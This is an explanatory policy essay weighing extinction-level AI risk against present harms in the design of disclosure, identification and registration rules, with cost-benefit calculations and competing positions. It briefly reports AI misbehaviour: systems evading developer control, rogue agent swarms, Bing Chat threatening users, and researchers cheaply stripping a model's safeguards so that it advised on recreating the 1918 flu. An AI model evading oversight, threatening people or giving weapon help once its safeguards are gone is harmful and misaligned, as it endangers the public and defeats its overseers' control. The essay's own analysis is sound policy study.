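# Should extinction-level risk from AI shape disclosure, identification and registration rules?

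## What the dispute is about

Some rules on artificial intelligence (AI) only require companies to give information. A company may have to tell customers that they are chatting with a program, label a synthetic picture as synthetic, enter a product in an official register, or publish its plan for keeping a powerful model safe. It may still build and sell the system. Since 2023, lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have argued over what these rules are for. Some want lawmakers to draft them with human extinction in mind, because they think advanced AI could kill everyone. Others want them aimed at harms that AI systems already cause, such as fraud, discrimination, deception and harm to children.

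People on both sides often talk past each other, partly because they use "catastrophic", "existential" and "extinction" as if the words were interchangeable.

### How large a disaster

Extinction-level risk is the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. Existential risk is broader and includes both extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Irreversibly losing control of human affairs to machines would be an existential catastrophe, even if no one died.

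American state legislators use "catastrophic risk" to cover harms far smaller than extinction. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

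Legislators chose the figure of 50 during drafting. An early version analyzed by California Assembly committee staff set the threshold at more than 100 people, and legislators had halved it by the time of a later Assembly analysis. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, all current US state bills of this type set the threshold between 50 and 100 deaths, or at $1 billion. The European Union also counts infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm.

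California's statute sets its threshold at 50 deaths from a "single incident". Extinction would kill some eight billion people, about 160 million times as many. An AI system that killed everyone would cross the threshold, but the law is not about extinction, because its definition treats all death tolls above the threshold alike. The words "single incident" also don't obviously cover a gradual process in which people hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back. The statute does share mechanisms with the fear of extinction. Its opening findings name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, though they do not mention extinction.

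### How AI might cause extinction

*Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, lists AI alongside engineered biology and nuclear weapons as technologies that threaten human civilization. These threats overlap, because an AI system that set out to kill people, or a person helped by one, might well use an engineered germ or a nuclear bomb.

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that grew out of an intergovernmental summit, describes three conditions for it. The system must be able to undermine human oversight. It must have a propensity to do so, either because somebody directed it to or because training gave it goals its developers never intended. And people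 must have deployed it where it has the opportunity, for example with access to cloud computers or a power grid. Unintended goals can arise in ordinary ways. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction) to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The fear is that a system capable of resisting correction could make a similar mistake.

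Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Some find it plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would detect problems in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked those abilities, partly because agents still lost track of long tasks. That judgment has dated quickly. Scribner (2026) reports in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* that by September OpenAI had rewritten its safety rules after an incident involving swarms of rogue AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

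AI could contribute to an engineered pandemic without going rogue, by helping a person with bad intentions. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Skeptics answer that a novice would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Killing everyone would be harder still. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, calculated in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in 2025 that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Such a pandemic would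 still count as extinction-level if the term includes the death of nearly all people. Vermeer's team still found extinction by this route plausible. Somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 percent lethality, and AI could help spread them around the world fast, but it would be difficult to reach communities that isolated themselves.

War is the third worry. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council that integrating AI with nuclear command and control was "a recipe for catastrophe", as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A machine might launch missiles. Rival militaries using many AI tools could also escalate a crisis in new ways, too fast for humans to keep much effective control, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and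 Global Risk*, a May 2026 briefing for policymakers. Vermeer's team doubted, though, that even the worst nuclear war would cause human extinction. If all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads went off, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. On that evidence, war is a catastrophic risk rather than an extinction risk, though on a scale far above California's threshold.

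The RAND team also found a less discussed route to extinction: a few hundred megatons of certain industrial greenhouse gases, far more potent than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Vermeer argues in Scientific American that, whatever the weapon, an AI system would need four things to succeed: an objective of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, the ability to persuade human helpers and stay hidden, and the means to keep operating after society collapsed. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on the web forum LessWrong, objects that the team gave no reason why a more advanced AI would keep to the three threats the team examined. This objection seems right, and it makes a disclosure rule harder to draft, since a regulator can ask a company what information about pathogens its model can provide but can hardly ask about a method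 that nobody has thought of.

### What makes a rule narrow

Disclosure is a duty to tell users, the public or a regulator something about an AI system. A common example is a notice in a bank's chat window that the assistant is a computer program. Developers may also have to disclose their safety frameworks, which are written plans for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models. They may have to disclose critical safety incidents too, which is the term in US state frontier laws for events that developers must report.

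Identification uses a mark or credential to let people recognize an AI system, its output or the person responsible for it. A label marking an online video as AI-made is one example. Registration is a duty to enter a system, a model or a developer in an official record, as when a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants has to file the product in a government database. The categories overlap somewhat, since a registration number also identifies what is registered.

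A rule is narrow if it requires disclosure, identification or registration without itself forbidding any system. Engineers also use "narrow AI" to mean a system that does one kind of job, but a narrow rule can apply to the broadest models in existence. California's frontier law, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations), a scale only a handful of companies can afford. It counts as narrow because developers don't need anyone's permission to go ahead.

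The alternative is licensing, under which a developer may not build or release a model until an official agrees. OpenAI called for licensing of frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS. Since then, the most demanding state proposals have failed, while lighter ones that resemble what companies already do have become law. The argument about extinction is therefore now about rules that many of the people most worried about extinction would not have chosen.

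### Four positions

Some critics would leave extinction out of the law and legislate only for present harms. One is Alex Hanna, whose book *The AI Con* is cited by the Federation of American Scientists for the view that AI is overhyped. If current systems are fundamentally limited and will stay so, there is little reason to write rules against their taking over. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, takes a milder position. It treats the existential danger as real but remote, and argues that because money and expertise are short, policymakers should give most, though not all, of their effort to more urgent problems. This position rested in part on a confident forecast, in July 2025, that AI firms were "not very close" to a system that could threaten humanity. Nine months later Anthropic restricted the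 release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The forecast now looks poor, but the argument about scarce resources does not depend on it.

The opposite position puts extinction first. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) is one response to a 2026 study of how people can build resilience in the age of AI. The respondent objects that the survey questions assume humans will still be around, and expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless something changes. The respondent warns that humanity could then lose all power and die out, suddenly or gradually, making every other effort at resilience futile. On this view, a rule about chatbots and consumers isn't wrong, but it doesn't address the risk that matters most.

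Vermeer wants to address both concerns by the same means, and writes that the responsible development practices that lower the risk of extinction will also reduce harms that are "less consequential but more certain to occur". Vermeer began the research as a skeptic about extinction and still opposes shutting down AI development. The argument was about how companies build AI and about safety research, not statutes. Applied to law, the idea would be that one well-designed duty to test and report can protect both bank customers and humanity as a whole.

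Michael Frank, then a senior fellow at CSIS, also wanted both, but through separate rules. In *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* (CSIS, 2023), Frank urged Congress to begin new AI legislation with existential risk, because the two parties agreed on it and because starting from the worst harms would guard against over-regulation. Existing agencies could handle the rest sector by sector. The election regulator could require campaigns to disclose AI-generated material in their advertising, and the consumer safety regulator could require large language models to carry information about their risks and limits. For extinction risk, Frank suggested technical safeguards, a chief AI safety officer at big developers, and safety certificates for staff who work on the most advanced systems. Disclosure in this scheme would therefore mainly address everyday harms. Frank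 also conceded there was "a dearth of mature ideas for limiting extinction risk".

### From Bletchley to Barbados

Official attention has shifted away from extreme risk and back in under four years. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories named in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement contains no proposals, which must have made it easier to sign. In the same release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also spoke of addressing immediate risks such as misinformation, so the campaign, which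 did much to put extinction on the political agenda, did not ask governments to choose between immediate and extreme risks.

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Their declaration emphasized the dangers of "frontier" AI, including misuse and problems of control, but also recognized effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. Official names later dropped the word "safety". The February 2025 meeting in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and India held an AI Impact Summit a year later. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS describes a turn toward sovereignty, investment and adoption. Brookings called the move away from existential risk in Paris "all to the good".

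By contrast, the scientists whose work began at Bletchley in effect started to treat the two sets of worries separately, as Frank had recommended for law. Their 2025 report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped those subjects to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving the broader concerns to other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel.

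New models revived the alarm. After Mythos, the White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable systems before release, but its June 2026 order made participation voluntary. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky jumps in capability. By September, Scribner reported, a senior Anthropic researcher was publicly putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. The same month, President Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it leaves companies free to define their own oversight.

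In November the word "safety" returned to the title of an international summit, held in Barbados. Guterres asked states there to agree within a year on a framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, and called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants called for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control and a basic level of computing power for poorer countries. In September, the Brookings podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) discussed whether existential fears overshadow immediate threats, an older complaint that persists.

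A legislator worried about fraud and a legislator worried about extinction might both vote to require reporting of near misses, but disagree about which events count, who reads the reports and how soon. Would a narrow rule drafted with extinction in mind differ from one drafted without it, and if so, how?

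## How a small chance of extinction enters the case for a rule

People who want lawmakers to draft narrow rules with extinction in mind often begin with a calculation that regulators already use for car safety and air pollution. They multiply the harm of an outcome by its probability to get the expected loss. A rule is worth having if it lowers the expected loss by more than the rule costs.

Regulators need a price for deaths to include them in the sum. American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is roughly $10 million. The figure comes from what people would pay to reduce small risks, not from what anyone would accept in exchange for dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million for a change that saves, on average, one of them.

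The figures in this example are invented, except for the value of $10 million per life. Suppose a country has 340 million people and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will kill them all. Their lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion in total, so the expected loss is $3.4 trillion. Now suppose a disclosure rule cuts the risk by one part in 10,000, from 0.1 percent to 0.09999 percent. On average the rule saves 34 lives, which makes it worth $340 million. If the original chance was only 1 in a million, the same rule saves about a thirtieth of a life on average and is worth $340,000, enough to pay a few officials for a year.

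The number of people who might die is the same in both versions, but the rule's value depends just as much on the chance of extinction and on how far the rule reduces that chance. Public debate is mostly about the chance of extinction. The reduction is at least as hard to estimate, because nobody has measured how a label or a register affects that chance.

### What a warning is worth

A disclosure rule makes AI safer only indirectly, when somebody learns something from it and then makes a better decision, so its worth is the value of information. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), a paper on when to give a decision-maker extra information, defines this as the expected reduction in decision risk from disclosure.

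In another invented case, a new kind of AI system has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and if it is, it will do $1 trillion of damage. A $100 billion safeguard would prevent all of it. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $50 billion (5 percent of $1 trillion), half the price of the safeguard. For a government that knows nothing more, doing nothing is the better choice, although it leaves a 5 percent chance of disaster.

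Suppose a disclosure rule gives the government a perfect warning. The government then buys the safeguard only in the 5 percent of cases where there is danger, and its expected cost drops from $50 billion to $5 billion, so the warning is worth $45 billion. If the warning catches only half of the dangerous cases, the government buys the safeguard in 2.5 percent of cases, which costs $2.5 billion on average, and suffers the full damage in another 2.5 percent, which costs $25 billion on average. The total is $27.5 billion, so this less accurate warning is still worth $22.5 billion.

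False alarms reduce the value further. If the poor warning also sounds in 10 percent of harmless cases, the government buys many safeguards it doesn't need, and the warning is worth only $13 billion. At about 24 percent, an alarm no longer makes danger likely enough to justify spending $100 billion, so the government may as well ignore it.

The value of a perfect warning also depends on how worried the government was to begin with:

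| Chance of danger | Lowest expected cost without a warning | Expected cost with a perfect warning | Value of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 5% | $50 billion | $5 billion | $45 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion |
| 50% | $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 90% | $100 billion | $90 billion | $10 billion |

Information is most useful to a government that is undecided, which here means one that puts the danger at 10 percent. Someone who puts it at 90 percent would adopt the safeguard anyway, so learning more would help them little. This may partly explain why the people most afraid of AI tend to be unimpressed by disclosure rules and ask for licensing.

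Companies' annual reports to investors offer some evidence of how well disclosures would warn regulators about AI risk. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with corporate disclosures, reports that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025, and that what they disclose is often generic. A regulator can't decide which companies to inspect from a warning that nearly three-quarters of them give. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), another study of annual reports, notes that a company that says a lot about AI risk isn't necessarily better governed than a silent one. It may just face more scrutiny or have more sophisticated investor relations. A silent company may have overlooked the risk or decided not to mention it, or AI may not matter much to its business. Reports to investors aren't safety reports,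 and a rule that asks specific questions might produce much more useful disclosures, but that depends on how lawmakers write it.

A warning is also worthless to a government that lacks the power or time to impose the safeguard, because its expected loss would be $50 billion with or without the warning.

### Two calculations with real prices

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI spending. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

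How much of that a country should actually spend depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's model, a person divides income between consumption now and measures that raise the chance of being alive later. At the best division,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk of extinction, and η is the effectiveness of spending, defined as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 if that life is valued at $10 million. If the risk is 1 percent and η is only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so the share of income worth spending is about 1.8 percent.

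Jones then replaces the fixed η with a curve on which each further dollar buys less safety. The main version assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction that arrives once, after ten years, and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best share falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and rises to 29.5 percent if Jones counts one future generation as large as the present population.

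Nobody knows the true values of these inputs, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values, letting the risk of extinction fall anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs, but zero in 33.1 percent. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026).

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's main version, that happens if the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. The invented example used the same 1 in 1,000 risk and gave an expected loss of $3.4 trillion. The two results are consistent because $3.4 trillion is the value of removing the risk entirely, while Jones asks how much safety a country can buy and assumes that spending a year of national output would remove only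 a quarter of the risk. A disclosure rule that costs a few million dollars could pass a test that a huge spending program fails, if the rule removes even a tiny fraction of the risk. Jones didn't model such rules.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, evaluate a list of measures with the cost-benefit test that American agencies apply to road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They base its probability mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over a century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade. On these estimates, an American alive today has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the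 chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley estimate that their measures would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume the measures would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, that saves 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range used by the Department of Transportation, and get $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7 percent a year for ten years, because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade. That leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Their best guess is that the measures would reduce the risk five times as much as they assume here.

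The weak step in the calculation is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a great many worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call that a low bar, and perhaps it is, but the figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. In their breakdown, most of the money would go to defenses against disease, and AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion of about $320 billion. The calculation is a good argument for spending more to prevent catastrophes in general, but it is very little help in deciding whether a particular AI rule is worth its cost.

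### Are the probabilities good enough?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor argue for keeping such numbers out of policy. They examine how a forecaster might justify a probability to a skeptic. Nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened, so forecasters can't count past cases the way insurers count accidents among similar drivers. They also have no theory of how people might lose control of a machine that compares with the physics and the thousands of small impacts astronomers use to work out the odds of a giant asteroid strike. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament that ran for months in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25 percent to 12 percent for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median among specialists in forecasting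 was 0.38 percent, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero.

Track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always knows the true probability, and the other is just as good but never gives a figure below 1 percent. With one common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. So a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career and no one could prove it. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds, holding that a government owes people more than a hunch as justification for limiting their freedom.

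Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates don't have to be accurate, because showing that the risk exceeds some low value is often enough. This is a good answer for a cheap rule. If the invented disclosure rule costs $10 million and, as before, removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, it pays for itself when the chance of extinction is higher than 1 in 34,000. The forecasting specialists' median was more than 100 times that, so a legislator could distrust every figure from the tournament and still have reason to vote for the rule.

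This answer depends on another number, the one part in 10,000, which has not been the subject of a forecasting tournament. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that policymakers need to know what a measure would change, and that with AI it's hard even to say what would happen without any measures, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. This uncertainty seems a more serious problem for narrow rules than disagreement about how likely extinction is. It applies whichever harm a rule addresses, although with fraud or discrimination it is at least possible to count cases before and after the rule takes effect.

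Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Another reader asked how they can be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't undermine their practical advice. They want governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader would add that the policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

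The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. All of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms of extinction forecasts seem to apply to these numbers too. Another estimate from the survey may be more useful to legislators. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. That death toll is close to the threshold in California's frontier law. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and both have a history that insurers and engineers can study. So someone who rejects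 every estimate of extinction risk can still calculate expected losses from catastrophic risk as state laws define it.

### Would a tiny chance justify anything?

If extinction is bad enough, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it might seem to outweigh everything else a government does. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternity in hell is worse than any sacrifice belief requires.

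The wager works because the stake is infinite. People who count everyone who might ever live among the victims of extinction come close to an infinite stake. Shulman and Thornley agree that a government that reasoned this way would go much too far. For tiny reductions in risk, it could raise taxes steeply, cut pensions and medical care, and build sealed underground colonies where residents train to restart civilization. It would lose the support of most citizens. Their own calculation avoids this because it counts only what living people would pay for their own safety. This puts a finite price on each life, so a small chance of extinction adds little to the case for a rule. At 1 in a million, the invented rule was worth only $340,000.

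That deals with infinite stakes, but Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about finite ones. They point out that when billions of lives are at risk, a 1 percent chance is enough to suggest drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. They have a point, since Jones starts from a 1 percent risk and arrives at spending almost a sixth of GDP. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has to dispute the 1 percent, the value placed on a life or how much spending reduces the risk. Calling the argument a Pascal's wager isn't enough, because 1 percent is not a tiny chance, and people insure their houses against much less likely losses.

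*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) comes closer to the wager. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while they gather information and build the expertise to regulate later. They would accept almost any financial cost for this. Even if there is a 95 percent chance that a measure is a waste, they write, a 5 percent chance of some positive impact would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation". That doesn't follow, because a 5 percent chance of some impact may be a 5 percent chance of a negligible impact, and the expected benefit can't be calculated without an estimate of the impact's size. Their proposal might still be good, since building an institution takes years and a government that waits for clear evidence of danger could start too late.

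### When caution does harm

Caution can also lead to deaths. Winter and Bullock give the example of nuclear power, which excessive regulation arguably made too expensive. Hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. Restrictions on AI might similarly prevent the development of a system that would have stopped a pandemic or a nuclear war. They might also push research to authoritarian countries and leave the world no safer. Jones reports a similar finding from a 2024 study of how large a one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year. In that study, relatively large risks could be worth taking if the AI also lowered death rates.

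The American law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin favor caution in the face of the same uncertainty. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, they do not think a catastrophe is likely, but they doubt that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle a technology whose benefits are as uncertain as its dangers. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 about situations in which people can list the possible events but can't attach probabilities to them. Frontier AI may be worse, according to *Dark Speculation* (2025), because people can't even list all the events.

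Arbel and colleagues recommend a rule called maximin for such cases. Under this rule, a regulator chooses the policy whose worst plausible outcome is least bad. In the example with the $100 billion safeguard, the worst result of doing nothing is $1 trillion of damage, and the worst result of buying the safeguard is a bill for $100 billion. A regulator following maximin would therefore buy the safeguard, even if the chance of danger were 1 in a million.

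Maximin avoids relying on unreliable probabilities, but it brings back the Pascalian problem that a tiny chance of extinction can decide the case. Arbel and colleagues try to prevent this by referring to plausible worst cases and non-trivial risks, but telling a trivial risk from a non-trivial one requires at least a rough idea of its probability. The answer also depends on which disasters the regulator considers. If they include a plague that only advanced AI could have stopped, holding AI back has a terrible worst case too.

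Arbel and colleagues have several replies to people who think the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. Regulating a technology is different from banning it. Many of the benefits also bring harms, as when automation makes a society richer by putting people out of work. If an asteroid were approaching and only powerful AI could deflect it, officials could relax the rules. And future generations can always decide to speed up, while nobody can reverse an extinction. This last reply is the strongest. The asteroid reply is weaker, because relaxing the rules wouldn't help if nobody had had time to build the system. Arbel and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that being slightly better prepared for one uncertain danger is no reason to avoid all regulation of another.

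The objection that caution backfires is strongest against bans and licensing. A company that has to publish its safety framework can still build systems that might cure diseases or stop a war. But if disclosure is valuable because governments impose restrictions after a warning, a mistaken warning can do the same damage as a mistaken ban.

Arbel and colleagues also argue that governments should regulate AI as a technology, from design and training onward, as well as through separate laws for lending, hiring and other uses. A law about one use covers only harms that somebody foresaw, and passing a law for every harm would be slow and leave gaps. People also use general-purpose models in ways their developers didn't intend. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 to strip the safeguards from a model that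 Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The altered model gave advice on how to recreate the 1918 influenza virus. Once people can download a model, officials are unlikely to be able to track every copy.

They would therefore have officials approve new systems in advance. But much of their reasoning also applies to narrow rules. A duty to report what a developer discovers while training a model is systemic in their sense, since it might reveal a danger that no legislator had thought of, whereas a duty to tell a bank's customers that they are chatting with a program is not. For someone worried about extinction, then, the stage of a system's life at which disclosure happens matters a great deal.

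### Evidence first?

A common reply is that governments should wait for evidence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science when he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist, wrote that lawmakers should not go beyond existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems.

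Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that governments that demand too much evidence before acting may never get it, because the companies that hold it have reasons not to share it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes became hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other researchers couldn't learn from them. Companies may also avoid writing problems down at all. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against putting a product's possible dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. A good record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986, and that record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety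 warnings.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the package is a process rule. Ignorance about AI can justify delaying a ban, but they argue that it doesn't justify delaying a process rule, because process rules give the government the information it lacks. Their example is a requirement to register any system whose development exceeds a certain cost or amount of computation. If the threshold turns out to be a poor guide to danger, some companies will have done unnecessary paperwork, but the government will have learned who is building the most powerful models.

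This is the value-of-information argument without the numbers, and it also partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. *Dark Speculation* recounts that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let doctors count and compare the risks of drugs. Reports of AI failures could eventually give forecasters something similar to count. They could show how often systems evade their developers' control in small ways and whether this is becoming more common, though they will never yield a statistical rate for extinction.

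Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that documentation is a burden. They reply that leading developers have already promised to do even the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. The second is that information will lead to heavier regulation later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from facts about the products it uses. Both replies are sound, but they don't address false alarms or the possibility that companies will overwhelm a regulator with generic documents, which the investor reports suggest is a real danger.

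Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures, including model registration, incident reports and labels on AI-made content, and describe all of them as risk-agnostic. On that view, a legislator can vote for them without deciding whether extinction or fraud matters more. That may be true, but whoever sets a register's threshold and writes the questions on its form needs to know which dangers the answers are supposed to reveal. A register that starts at a very high level of computation collects facts about the largest models, where people who fear a loss of control expect trouble, but nothing about a small program that unfairly rejects job applicants.

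## Whether concern about extinction crowds out present harms

Since 2023, critics have argued that fear of extinction leads lawmakers to focus on a dramatic danger that may never arrive instead of fraud, biased hiring software and abusive deepfakes, which need attention now.

The complaint combines several claims. One is that ordinary people who hear about extinction care less about harms that already exist. Another is that legislators, who can pass only so many bills in a session, spend their time on the wrong ones. A third is the suspicion that companies like the subject because an executive who warns of a future catastrophe looks responsible and gets a say in the rules. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and they need different evidence, since a survey of newspaper readers can't show what a legislative committee left off its agenda.

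### The critics' case

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Four researchers who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots", replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They objected that the letter dealt with imaginary "powerful digital minds" and with none of the harms under way: the exploitation of workers and mass taking of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of digital minds shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine.

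Yet they agreed with the letter's call for watermarks and other ways of telling real media from synthetic media, which they said they had proposed themselves in 2021. They mostly wanted government to require disclosure, so that people would always know when they are looking at synthetic media and developers would have to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. So the two sides in the first big public quarrel about extinction and present harms agreed on at least one narrow rule.

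Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, made the complaint more bluntly. When Geoffrey Hinton began to warn about AI in May 2023, they wrote that people should recognize "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to today's problems.

The most careful version of this argument is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by four AI researchers in the magazine Noema. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, since machines depend on people for power, chips and repairs, and a fully automated economy would take a long time to build. Much of their case would stand even if the risk were somewhat larger, because governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can study only some problems, and funders pay for whatever society calls a priority. People also take cues from one another about what deserves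 attention, so a whole field can swing toward one subject. Making extinction a global priority would therefore draw effort away from surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They point out that society already accepts this reasoning for asteroids, and spends little on deflecting them because other problems are more pressing.

Richards and colleagues also argue that some rules that make sense against a rogue AI could get in the way of other aims. Limits on publishing a model for anyone to download might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but they might also make AI less transparent and help monopolies. This point is more useful to legislators than the general complaint about attention, because they can check it one rule at a time.

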